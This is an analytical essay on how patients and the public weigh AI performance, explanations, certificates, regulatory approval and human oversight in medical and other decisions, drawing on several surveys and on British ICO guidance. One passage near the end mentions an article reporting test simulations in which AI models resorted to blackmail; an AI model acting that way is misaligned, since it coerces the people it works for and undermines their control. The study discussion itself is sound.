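Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and that AI better than a specialist was nearly three times as important as FDA approval. Both conclusions depend on using AI worse than a general practitioner as the starting point. Such a model is a poor choice for any diagnosis, and avoiding it accounts for 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Moving from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds only 13.4, which is less than the presence of a clinician adds and only slightly more than FDA approval does.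 Without the worst option, the researchers would probably have reported that patients care most about having a clinician there.

Respondents on average preferred an AI as good as a specialist with no clinician present to a poor AI with a clinician present, by 24.8 points to 18.4. The headline of the University of Michigan's press release on the same data, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, instead makes the clinician a condition for accepting AI.

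Approval raised the chance of choosing a visit even though respondents had already been told how well the AI performed. They may have doubted the performance claim and taken approval as a sign that somebody had checked it. They may also have thought that approval covered other matters, such as what happens when the system fails. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would explain why people want both an accuracy figure and an independent check.

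Certification by the local hospital counted for 3.3 points less than FDA approval, a small but clear difference. Bracic and colleagues point out that local checks may be the most relevant to an individual patient, because the same system can perform differently in different places. The survey doesn't quite show that people prefer national checks to local ones, because the Mayo Clinic, which stood in for a proposed network of national testing laboratories, is one of the most famous hospitals in the country. Respondents might have thought less of a national laboratory they had never heard of, or more of a local hospital they knew by name.

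The results for training data provide some evidence on how people interpret missing information. Respondents liked visits that used AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy people no less than visits for which they were told nothing about the data, although they clearly preferred representative data to either. They may have assumed the worst when told nothing. This would support the suspicion that participants in the watch experiment took a missing line about approval to mean that the device had not been approved. Alternatively, white or wealthy respondents may have been content with data about people like themselves, and their answers may have offset other people's objections. Men and women, at least, did not differ significantly in their preferences.

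Representative data may also have had a larger effect because it was described plainly. It added 11.9 points here, whereas external validation added 2.8 in the watch experiment. Both concern whether results will hold for patients unlike those the developers started with, but a reader can understand "a representative United States population" without training. The two figures come from different surveys with different alternatives, so they are only weak evidence about the effect of wording.

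### Reasons and testing in the same experiment

Two other experiments let people weigh reasons for a result against evidence of testing. Ploug and colleagues first ran two focus groups to choose which features of the AI systems to include. They then surveyed 1,027 adults in Denmark, a sample designed to represent the population, and 61% of those invited took part. In each of 12 tasks, respondents chose one of three hospital AI systems or none.

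In the table below, a feature's gain is the difference in weight between its worst and best versions. The feature's share of the total gain across all features is roughly what Ploug and colleagues call its importance.

| Feature | From worst to best | Gain | Reported importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The system is responsible for the decision, or a physician is | 3.80 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None, or as explainable as a physician's decision | 1.94 | 27.3% |
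| Discrimination | Not tested for biased decisions, or tested | 1.20 | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a physician, or significantly better | 0.59 | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Treatment planning, or diagnosis | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Used for all cases, or only for less severe ones | 0.12 | 1.5% |

Explanation mattered far more than performance in the Danish survey, whereas the British jurors had overwhelmingly chosen accuracy for healthcare. The range of options may explain the difference. The jurors' options ranged from a system worse than a human expert to one much better, while every system in the Danish survey was at least as good as a physician. Ploug and colleagues say that including worse systems would probably have made performance more important. They left such systems out because they thought hospitals would be unlikely to adopt them. In the American rash survey,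 too, improvements beyond the level of an ordinary doctor mattered less than having a clinician present.

The weights allow a direct comparison between explanations and bias testing. A system that is as explainable as a physician but untested for bias scores 1.106 − 0.602 = 0.504. An otherwise equal system that has been tested for bias but offers no explanation scores −0.836 + 0.602 = −0.234. The difference is 0.738, so the logit formula predicts that about 68 people in 100 would choose the explainable, untested system.

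The prediction reverses if the explanation is poorer. A system that is "not as explainable" as a physician has a weight of −0.270 for explanation instead of 1.106. About 65 in 100 people would prefer a tested system that gives no reasons to this one. Both predictions are approximate because they treat everyone as having the average weights. But they suggest that whether people prefer reasons or assurance depends on the quality of the reasons.

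It is unclear, though, what kind of explanation respondents had in mind. Ploug and colleagues admit that comparing the system with a physician reveals little about the kind people want. A physician can say what caused a result, but also how certain it is, what else it might be and what to do next. Some of those answers would be assurance information. The survey's introduction may also have made some features seem more important, because it warned that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unjustly and that their conclusions can be difficult to explain. Ploug and colleagues consider the risk of bias low because the description is accurate, but even an accurate warning can direct attention, and this one mentioned explanation and discrimination just before people chose.

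In the other experiment, Hendrix (2020) asked 91 American doctors and nurse practitioners to choose between two AI products for breast cancer screening and a radiologist working alone. The participants refer women for mammograms but do not interpret the images. The weights below come from Hendrix's dissertation, *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnostics*, and the last column gives each gain as a share of the total. The experiment also appeared in a journal, as Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues (2020), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

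| Feature | From least to most preferred | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% to 94% | 2.68 | 28% |
| Specificity | 85% to 94% | 1.68 | 18% |
| Understandable reasoning | To nobody, or to clinicians | 1.56 | 16% |
| Supporting evidence | Observational data, or a randomised trial | 1.24 | 13% |
| Radiologist's involvement | Reviews no images, or all of them | 1.16 | 12% |
| Diversity of data | Represents 50% of patients well, or 100% | 1.16 | 12% |

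Hendrix had expected sensitivity and understandable reasoning to matter most, and was right about sensitivity. Understandable reasoning mattered slightly more than evidence from a trial, but with 91 respondents the difference could be due to chance. The average weights imply a split of about 58 to 42 in favour of a product with understandable reasoning and only observational evidence over one with a randomised trial behind it and reasoning that nobody can follow. Every product in the experiment had some evidence behind it, so the results cannot show how the providers would have treated a product with none.

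Hendrix also included reasoning that only AI experts could understand. This version accounted for nearly half of the total gain from understandability, even though the provider could not follow the reasoning. Part of the apparent demand for reasons may therefore be a demand that someone competent be able to inspect them. That is closer to oversight than to an explanation for the provider's own use, and it resembles the BritainThinks participants' wish to have details published for experts to examine.

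Of the 91 respondents, 69 joined through snowball recruitment, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know, so the respondents may have had more in common than a random sample would. They also made their choices as professionals recommending a test to someone else, so their answers are poor evidence of what the women having the mammograms would want to know.

### What people want from the doctor

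A doctor's involvement mattered a lot to the public in all three surveys, but the doctor's role differed. In the watch experiment, the patient's provider would verify the results. In the rash survey, a clinician was present during the visit. In the Danish survey, a physician was responsible for the decision. Each role combines several things a patient might want, such as a second check, a conversation, a physical examination or someone to hold accountable.

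The Danish result is particularly hard to interpret because the alternative was that "the system" would be responsible. Software can't apologise, lose its licence or pay compensation, so some respondents may have taken this to mean that nobody would be responsible. Others may have thought mainly of who makes the decision. So the feature that accounted for nearly half of the total importance mixes human oversight with accountability.

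Bracic and colleagues included the clinician to represent human oversight of the AI, but a clinician in the room could also give causal reasons. Some of the 18.4 points may therefore reflect a wish for reasons, such as an explanation of what a photograph of a rash showed. Researchers could test this by describing one clinician who checks every diagnosis but never meets the patient, and another who explains the diagnosis but cannot change it.

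Hendrix's experiment better isolates the effect of checking, because the radiologist reviews images and does not talk to the patient. Respondents valued having a radiologist review only the 30% of images most likely to contain cancer almost as much as having one review them all, and they valued both much more than no review. About 24% disagreed and wanted a radiologist to confirm every image. Nobody asked patients in these surveys to choose between partial and full review, although the answer would affect how many radiologists a screening programme needs.

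In the watch experiment, provider oversight raised the chance of use by 30.1 points among participants aged 55 or over, and by 13 to 14 points among younger ones. People over 55 are more likely to have atrial fibrillation, so the average for the whole sample probably understates how much the likely users of such a watch care about oversight. Every participant had imagined a recommendation from their provider, which may have reassured them about privacy and safety before they read the label. Bracic and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people were much more likely to choose AI if a primary care clinician nudged them towards it.

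### From the survey to the clinic

Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses they examined. Because the range of options greatly affects such rankings, this result may partly reflect how poorly the worst hypothetical systems performed. How a system presents information was among the features researchers included most often, but it was the least important in nine of the 30 uses. Much of an experiment, like much of an interview question list, can cover things that people care little about.

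The review also cites evidence that choice experiments correctly predict more than 93% of real choices. That is encouraging for choices people make in ordinary life, such as whether to have a vaccination. But patients seldom choose between two AI systems, and Bracic and colleagues note that clinics rarely tell them about a system's performance, training data or governance. Survey respondents have the information on the screen and have agreed to read it. A patient in a waiting room may not look at the label at all, so even an element with a large weight in the experiment could have no effect.

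Zhu and colleagues defend using an invented device on the grounds that giving patients different accuracy figures for the same real device would mean deceiving some of them. This objection applies to performance figures, but not to everything on a label. A clinic could print a real device's true approval status on some labels and leave it off others, as long as patients could get the information by asking. Researchers could then count how many patients asked for it and how many agreed to use the device. This would show whether people miss the information when no rival label reminds them of it. Researchers could test a promise to explain each alert in the same way. Such a study would not show whether patients who trust the device more after reading the label have good reason to, because that depends on how well the device works and how much its approval involved.

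## How people respond to certificates, accuracy figures and promises of oversight

A patient who trusts a device more after reading its label is better off only if the device deserves that trust. Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its real performance. Most experiments on assurances such as certificates measure only whether trust rises. To test whether certificates improve calibration, researchers would have to show people good and bad systems, with and without certificates, and see whether the certificates help people tell them apart.

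### A Swiss label for digital services

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland about the Digital Trust Label. A non-profit foundation developed the label for digital services in general. To get it, a company has outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A committee reviews the audit report, and the company must fix any failings. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

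The survey sample matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated both uses again, this time knowing the AI had received it.

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Rise |
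|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

People trusted a labelled AI in a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled one in a low-stakes use. How much the label raised ratings is uncertain, because everyone rated the systems without it first and could easily guess what the researchers expected to change. No comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. The experiment also did not vary how well the systems worked, so it cannot show whether the label would have raised trust in a bad system just as much.

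When asked whether the label addressed their concerns about AI, 55% of participants said yes, 21% said no and the rest could not say. The interviews suggest that it eased worries about how companies store and protect personal data and who else sees it, which interviewees thought the label covered well. But the label included no accuracy figures. One interviewee wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been correct 99% of the time rather than 80%, and some feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust".

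People may also think a label covers more than it does. One of the duties under "reliability" is to keep the service running, but a running service can still give wrong answers. "Fair user interaction" requires equal treatment of users, and only two of the 12 interviewees said its definition matched what they had expected, compared with 11 for security. In hiring, the user is usually the recruiter, so an applicant who sees the label might wrongly conclude that auditors had checked whether the software treats applicants fairly.

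### Who should award the certificate

When asked an open question about who should award such a label, 49% of the Swiss participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees said auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they check.

People who rely on a certificate trust the certifier instead of judging the system themselves. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, reports that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. A government certificate may therefore do little for people who distrust the government, such as a job-seeker who suspects the employment agency of working against them. The Swiss survey did not test this, because it measured which certifier people preferred but did not vary who had awarded the label.

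Preferences may also depend on what people use AI for. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about colour-coded labels for AI models, similar to the energy labels on household appliances. The interviewees were divided between self-certification and certification by a third party. One said that a label with "a university stamp on it" seemed more trustworthy. Some talked about using AI to monitor machines or make up for a shortage of skilled workers. A company can try out a tool before relying on it, which a loan applicant can't do, so companies may find self-certification more acceptable.

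Colour-coded labels have an advantage over certificates because they can show a poor result. Scharowski and colleagues point out that when a voluntary certificate is missing, nobody can tell whether the system failed the audit or the company never applied. But labels can also change what people care about, as when those tested by Fischer and colleagues nudged interviewees to give more weight to sustainability.

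### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes the classic experiments on accuracy figures. Participants read about a real speed dater and guessed whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Each participant did this 40 times.

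The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some received no information about the model's accuracy, while others learned that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They used 40 cases on which the models made identical predictions, so that everyone got the same advice. Halfway through, participants learned how often they and the model had been right so far, which for the model was always 80%.

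Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate were more likely to follow it than the others. Those who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as people who had received no figure. A low figure did not clearly reduce trust, possibly because people who receive no figure already assume that a model is mediocre.

The feedback made the stated accuracy much less important. Before the feedback, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer when they initially disagreed with it. Afterwards, it explained 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

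In a second experiment, with 757 participants, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the stated accuracy when feedback showed that the model had been right only 55% of the time, but the effect remained when feedback showed 100%. A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, varied both the stated and the observed accuracy. People who had seen the model do well followed it more afterwards, whatever its stated accuracy. The stated accuracy mattered even after a poor performance, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

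People can therefore learn to distrust a bad model if they see its results. A radiologist who uses the same software every day may get such feedback, but a patient with one scan or an applicant with one rejection does not. The patient and the applicant have to rely on the stated accuracy figure, which influenced participants most before they saw any results.

Later experiments suggest that giving people more performance information, or explaining it better, doesn't solve this. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also showed participants the model's confidence in each prediction, which affected trust less than the model's stated and observed accuracy did. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure. People found the figure easier to understand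 but did not necessarily get better at deciding when to rely on the system.

### Warnings about a skin cancer classifier

In a more recent experiment, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy. To measure calibration directly, the researchers compared the ratings with how well the system had done on those images.

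Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

The examples made little difference, whether confident or unconfident. Only the warning had a fairly consistent effect on calibration. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed how closely people's trust matched performance on three of six benchmarks, and how closely their accuracy estimates matched it on four. It had no such effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

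Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 images. The set explained on average 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust, and the introduction added 3%. But this comparison probably exaggerates how much people learned from the cases. Someone who always gives a trust rating of 70% is 10 points off with a set on which the system is right 60% of the time, and 20 points off with a set on which it is right 90% of the time. The set therefore affects their calibration even if they have noticed nothing. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

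Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which predictions were correct. The speed-dating participants, who adjusted their trust, did not learn this either, but they did find out how often the model had been right overall.

### How a true figure can mislead

Someone who understands an accuracy figure can still draw the wrong conclusion about their own result. If 10,000 people take a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a condition that 2% of them have, the results are as follows.

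| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Negative result | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The test is right for 9,500 of the 10,000 people, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But of the 680 people with a positive result, only 190 have the condition, which is 28%. Someone who reads "95% accurate" on the label and then gets a positive result is likely to be far too worried. The result still raises their chance of having the condition from 2% to 28%, which may well justify a second test. A negative result is much more reassuring than the label suggests, since it is right 99.9% of the time.

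The missing information is the base rate, the share of the people tested who have the condition. A positive result from the same test would be right 83% of the time if the base rate were 20%, and 95% if it were 50%. The stroke software's flags were right 95% of the time in Wrocław partly because nearly half the scans there showed damage.

Patients also need to know who took part in the test, because sensitivity can differ between groups. Suppose sensitivity is 70% for a group that makes up one in ten of the people with the condition, and just under 98% for everyone else. The overall figure is still 95%, but someone in the smaller group who has the condition has a 30% chance of being missed, six times the 5% that the overall figure implies.

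Publishing separate results for each group would address this, but results for small groups are imprecise. If a study included 20 people with the condition from one group and the test detected it in 19 of them, the sensitivity for that group would again be 95%, but the data would also be compatible with a true figure of about 75%. Each percentage therefore has to appear with the number of people it is based on.

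It would be more useful to tell the patient with a positive result that about 28 in 100 people with this result have the condition, and then to tell her who took part in the test and how well it worked for people of her age, sex or ethnic group. The same applies outside medicine, for example to benefit claimants whom a fraud model flags. But the results with analogies are a reason to test whether such statements improve decisions.

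### Promises that a human is in charge

In an online experiment, Naomi Aoki tested how people respond to the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop", a phrase from her paper's title as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*. People initially trusted an AI system more if they learned that a human was involved, before they had any experience of the system or the people overseeing it. If the oversight doesn't work, the promise makes people trust a system they should be wary of.

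In a 2022 survey of policies on human oversight of algorithms, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies assign to them. They sometimes follow an algorithm too readily, sometimes ignore it when it is right, and are bad at judging how accurate its predictions are.

AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from an American organisation for nurse leaders, describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They used AI predictions to judge which remotely monitored patients would soon need urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but their performance fell sharply when the AI was wrong, which is when a human reviewer is supposed to help most. Most of the participants were students, and experienced nurses might resist wrong predictions better.

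Oversight can increase the number of errors. Suppose an AI system gets five of 100 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects one of these errors but also changes two correct results, six results end up wrong. To judge a promise of oversight, a patient or applicant would need to know how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce, or at least the combined error rate of system and reviewer. The NICE committee found no eligible evidence of that kind for stroke software.

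### How much people think testing can do

Whether a statement about testing reassures people also depends on what they think testing can achieve. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about this in an experiment with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found little sign that it does.

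Before reading anything, participants answered three questions about how far testing an AI system can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking, and prevent harm to people. The five possible answers ranged from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". The average score was about 2.2. Results for the other questions suggest that the researchers scored answers from 0 to 4, which would put the average slightly above "to a moderate extent". On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be slightly above "to a small extent". Either way, the average participant thought that testing helps but leaves a good deal of risk.

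One group of 97 people then read three articles about severe dangers from AI, and their average confidence in testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The other four groups read neutral descriptions of AI, and their averages rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. Compared with them, the group that read about dangers lost about half a point. The questions after the reading were different, covering harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes, but all five groups answered the same ones, so the new questions don't explain why only one group's average fell.

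One of the three articles described simulations in which researchers tested AI models and found that they would resort to blackmail. Reading about a test that uncovers a serious flaw may make people less confident in testing, even though the test worked. The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone in the group read all three articles. If it is right, a company that publishes the faults its testers found could end up less trusted than a competitor that publishes only a certificate.

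The questions were about AI in general, so the answers do not show how much people would value a particular test of a particular system. In the choice experiments, patients gave considerable weight to regulatory approval. The two findings are compatible because a person can doubt that testing removes every flaw and still prefer a device that has passed a test.

Calling a system trustworthy may have less effect. Hou and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Dorsch and Deroy, describing AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable" did not change people's judgements overall.

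### Empty reassurance

If a certificate raises trust whether or not the system is any good, the companies with the worst systems have the most to gain from one. Some of the Swiss interviewees worried that the criteria could be "empty promises", and one described the label's four headings as beautiful words that people often don't read. Participants in the survey gave higher ratings after reading a description of the label, and a worthless label with an equally good description might have had the same effect.

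A certificate helps people identify good systems only if the certifier passes good systems at a higher rate than bad ones. Suppose 50 of 100 systems are good. If a certifier passes 45 of the good systems and 15 of the bad ones, 75% of the certified systems are good. If it passes 45 of each, only half are good, the same share as before certification, so people learn nothing from the certificate. People who see only the certificate may not be able to tell which kind it is.

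Independent testing is one reply to the objection. A certifier with no stake in the result has less reason to pass bad systems. But companies may withhold information that outside auditors need because they consider it a trade secret, and they rarely publish the results of their internal audits. Scharowski and colleagues suggest cooperative audits as a compromise between the two. Certifiers may also be less independent if companies can choose and pay them, because a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Interviewees also feared that a large number of competing labels would confuse people. A certifier could give some evidence of its strictness by publishing how many applicants fail.

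Another response is to publish the methods. The interviewees wanted to know how the label's creators had chosen the criteria, how auditors weighed them and who the auditors were. Most people would never read the details, but an expert could discover from them, for example, that a company had tested its software only on hospital patients with obvious symptoms. Publication helps only if somebody reads what is published, and the British register of government algorithms shows that this isn't guaranteed.

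Penalties for false claims would make empty reassurance more expensive. Suppose a false certificate earns a company £1 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten. If the company keeps the money and has nothing else to lose, the fine has to exceed £10 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the authorities caught half of all offenders, just over £2 million would be enough. Penalties therefore depend on independent testers and published methods, because hardly anyone would get caught without them. Some manufacturers misuse the CE mark, which declares that a product meets European rules, by putting it on products that don't. Others responded by introducing additional quality labels, which confused consumers further.

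A company can truthfully advertise a system as "95% accurate" to people whose positive results are right 28% of the time, so even strict penalties for false claims would not stop it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify what companies must disclose with a performance figure, starting with the base rate and the people they tested the system on.

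## Six types of explanation in British guidance, and what the law requires

In May 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. The citizens' juries were part of the research behind it. Besides the reasons for a decision, the guidance covers error rates, security, measures against bias and how to obtain a human review. The law does not require organisations to follow the guidance, and is narrower. It entitles some people to the reasons for an automated decision, but hardly ever to the results of tests on the system that made it.

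### Six subjects, each in two forms

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists the six types of explanation in the guidance, each of which has two forms. A process-based explanation describes how an organisation designed, tested and governed a system, while an outcome-based explanation describes what happened in one decision.

| Type | About the system (process-based) | About this decision (outcome-based) | Purposes the ICO lists |
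|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation made sure it could explain the system's logic | How the inputs led to the result, in everyday language, and how the result applies to this person | Challenging a decision; changing one's behaviour |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable at each stage, including outside suppliers | How to ask for a human review, how long it takes and what the reviewer will consider | Challenging a decision; information |
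| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and who checked their quality | Which data about this person the system used, and their sources | Challenging a decision; reassurance |
| Fairness | Measures against bias, and the results of fairness tests | How the system treated similar people | Trust; challenging a decision |
| Safety and performance | How the organisation tests and monitors accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Whether the system ran properly in this case, with its performance figures | Reassurance; information; challenging a decision |
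| Impact | How the organisation assessed the effects on people and society, and how it monitors them | What each possible result would mean for this person | Knowing the consequences before taking part; reassurance |

An organisation can choose which of the six types of explanation to give. The ICO advises it to base the choice on the setting, the decision and the audience, which may be the person affected, the staff who use the system or an auditor. Causal reasons fall mainly under rationale, while most assurance information falls under safety and performance, responsibility or fairness.

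The guidance treats the six types unequally. According to the ICO's *Part 2*, the volume for technical teams, organisations can draw most types of explanation from their own records of how they govern a system. Its technical help is mostly about choosing models whose logic people can follow and extracting reasons from other models.

### Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness

Safety and performance is the type closest to what the ICO had suggested jurors might want in place of reasons. It covers four properties.

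| Property | What it means | Evidence the ICO asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of cases the system gets right, with related measures such as sensitivity and specificity | Which measures the organisation chose and why; the overall result in testing; any external validation; whether the training data are up to date and resemble the people affected; checks for decline over time |
| Reliability | How dependably the system does what its developers intended | How the organisation measures it; results of formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification |
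| Security | Whether the system resists tampering, stays available and keeps information confidential | How the organisation measures it; who can access the system, when and how; how it protects personal data |
| Robustness | Whether the system keeps working in practice, including when something goes wrong | Stress tests against attacks, mistakes by staff and, for systems that learn by trial and error, pursuit of a distorted goal |

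Reliability is hard to apply to modern AI. An engineer can prove that the stroke software follows its scoring rule, because the rule is precise. Nobody can write an equally precise rule for what a tumour looks like, so engineers have no complete specification for verifying a neural network that detects tumours. They can sometimes prove narrower claims, such as that a tiny change in brightness will not alter the result. Checking whether the network finds tumours in real patients is validation, which the ICO places under accuracy.

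The ICO's example of how to choose an accuracy measure contains a mistake. The ICO suggests maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives, but precision is the share of flags that are right, so it does not count missed cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the software flags only the ten most obvious cases. All ten flags are right, so precision is 100%, but the software has missed 90 patients. Sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the software flags, is only 10%. A hospital that followed the ICO's example could publish a high precision figure while its software missed many cases.

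The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee that a particular decision is accurate, but still expects it to give assurance that the system ran reliably, securely and robustly in that case. A hospital might confirm from its logs that it used the approved version of the software and that the scan was sharp enough. These checks rule out some errors, but the software can still miss a tumour when it runs as intended.

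The rest of the outcome-based evidence is about the system as a whole. The ICO recommends showing validation results with their uncertainty, and suggests a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong results like the one from Wrocław) and an ROC curve, which shows how many more false alarms a system produces as its operators lower the threshold to catch more cases. This evidence is the same for every patient, so it fits the definition of a process-based explanation better.

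The ICO also asks organisations to make these measures understandable to the people affected, but it lets the organisations choose the measures. A company could therefore publish its system's overall accuracy without saying how often the system's positive results are right.

### The cancer diagnosis

An annexe to the guidance works through an invented case in which a healthcare organisation uses AI to look for cancer in scans. The case covers six tasks: choosing which types of explanation matter most, preparing the data, building the system, translating its results into plain reasons, training the staff, and presenting the explanation.

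The organisation prioritises four types of explanation. It chooses rationale to account for the result, impact because the diagnosis may be a matter of life and death, responsibility because patients will want to know whom to ask about the result, and safety and performance to reassure them that the system is accurate and safe. Data and fairness come second. The annexe treats fairness mainly as a question of whether the training data represent the patients, on the grounds that scans are biological rather than social data.

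The system is a neural network, whose workings are too complex to follow directly, so its designers add software that highlights the regions of the image that most influenced the prediction. Before using the system, staff learn how to interpret its error rates and to treat its output as only one part of the diagnosis. The oncologist receives the network's estimate of the probability that an area contains cancer, along with the highlighted image and the system's performance figures. The oncologist then shows the patient the image and explains how confident the doctors are in the result, given the system's record and the other clinical evidence.

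Here the patient learns about the system's performance from a doctor who has weighed it against her other results. That is probably more useful to her than an accuracy figure on a label, and it resembles what the pathologists in the Google interviews wanted for themselves. But it depends on the doctor judging the system's accuracy well, which Green found people do badly.

Like the stroke software's marked regions, the highlighted image doesn't show what made a region look abnormal. False alarms come with a highlighted region too.

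The example also includes no performance figures, so it doesn't show how the hospital should present a disappointing one, which is the hardest case. If the system missed one tumour in five, a hospital that aimed only to reassure patients would have a reason to leave that out, but a patient with a negative result would need to know it.

### Assurance cases

For process-based explanations, another annexe recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets a goal, with evidence attached. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them under the name of safety cases. An assurance case has four parts:

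1. The goal, such as safety, comes from an assessment of what could go wrong where the organisation will use the system.
2. Claims state which properties the system needs to meet the goal. One might be that the system is sufficiently robust.
3. Arguments connect each claim to the evidence. For robustness, the annexe suggests arguing that the developers trained the system on deliberately distorted examples to imitate harsh conditions.
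4. The evidence consists of records from the system's design and use that someone else could check.

Organisations are supposed to start the case when a project begins and keep it up to date once the system is in use. Because the goal comes first, they have to decide what the system must achieve before they know which tests it will pass.

The annexe's argument about robustness would not satisfy a careful reviewer, because a system may still fail on distorted examples even if its developers trained it on them. The reviewer would ask how often it fails on distorted examples it has never seen, and what failure rate the organisation counts as "sufficiently" robust. If the maker of the stroke software claimed that it copes with patients who move during the scan, the accuracy figures from Wrocław would not support the claim, because they leave out the unscored scans, where movement was the usual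 problem.

An outsider can find such a gap only if somebody has written the argument down, which is the main advantage of an assurance case over a certificate or a single accuracy figure. The main weakness is that the author is usually the organisation that wants to use the system, and an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger.

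A patient could rely on a short summary of the case only if someone independent had examined the whole of it.

### Faults in the classification

A classification should let two people who sort the same item put it in the same place. The ICO's often does not.

The clearest example is formal verification, which the ICO lists both as an outcome-based explanation of the rationale and as process-based evidence of reliability. Only the second fits the definitions, because a proof that software meets its specification exists before the software processes anyone's scan, and it does not identify what in the scan produced the result.

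The representativeness of the training data appears under three types: data, fairness, and safety and performance. The ICO acknowledges the overlap between the first two. Information about what would have changed a result, which is a causal reason, appears under fairness, to show whether someone of a different ethnicity would have had the same result, and under impact, to show what the person could do differently next time. The ICO doesn't mention it under rationale, even though helping people change their behaviour is one of that type's two purposes.

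The purposes do little to separate the types either. The ICO lists challenging a decision as a purpose of five of the six types, and suggests that some of the information under the sixth, impact, could also support a challenge. The division into process-based and outcome-based explanations is also unclear in places. The ICO admits that an explanation of responsibility is, strictly speaking, entirely process-based, yet it lists instructions for requesting a review as the outcome-based part. A claimant needs those instructions, but they do not explain what happened in her case.

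The chapter includes questions about external validation but not about approval by a regulator or certification by an outside body, which mattered considerably to American patients. Some of its other entries are of little use to the people affected. Under rationale, for instance, the ICO lists whether the organisation chose a model that is interpretable enough for the decision at stake, which is a question for the developers and one a patient is unlikely to ask.

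These faults would cause problems in a survey that used the list. If a respondent chose "rationale", the researchers could not tell whether she wanted the reasons for her own result or proof that the software follows its specification. A stricter classification would need a rule for assigning each item to a type.

The ICO also reports no test of whether people who receive the six types of explanation find them useful. The jurors compared accuracy with causal reasons before the list existed. An organisation can use the list to check for omissions, but the list is not evidence that patients or applicants want all six types or would understand them.

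### The status of the guidance in 2026

The guidance describes good practice. The ICO says it is neither a statutory code nor comprehensive advice on data protection law.

Parliament has since changed that law. According to a UK government summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, organisations may now make significant decisions about people by purely automated means in more circumstances if they provide certain safeguards. After the Act passed in June 2025, the ICO marked its existing guidance as under review. The notice on the explanation guidance now says only that the Act's data protection provisions are in force, and the chapter on the six types still doesn't mention the new safeguards.

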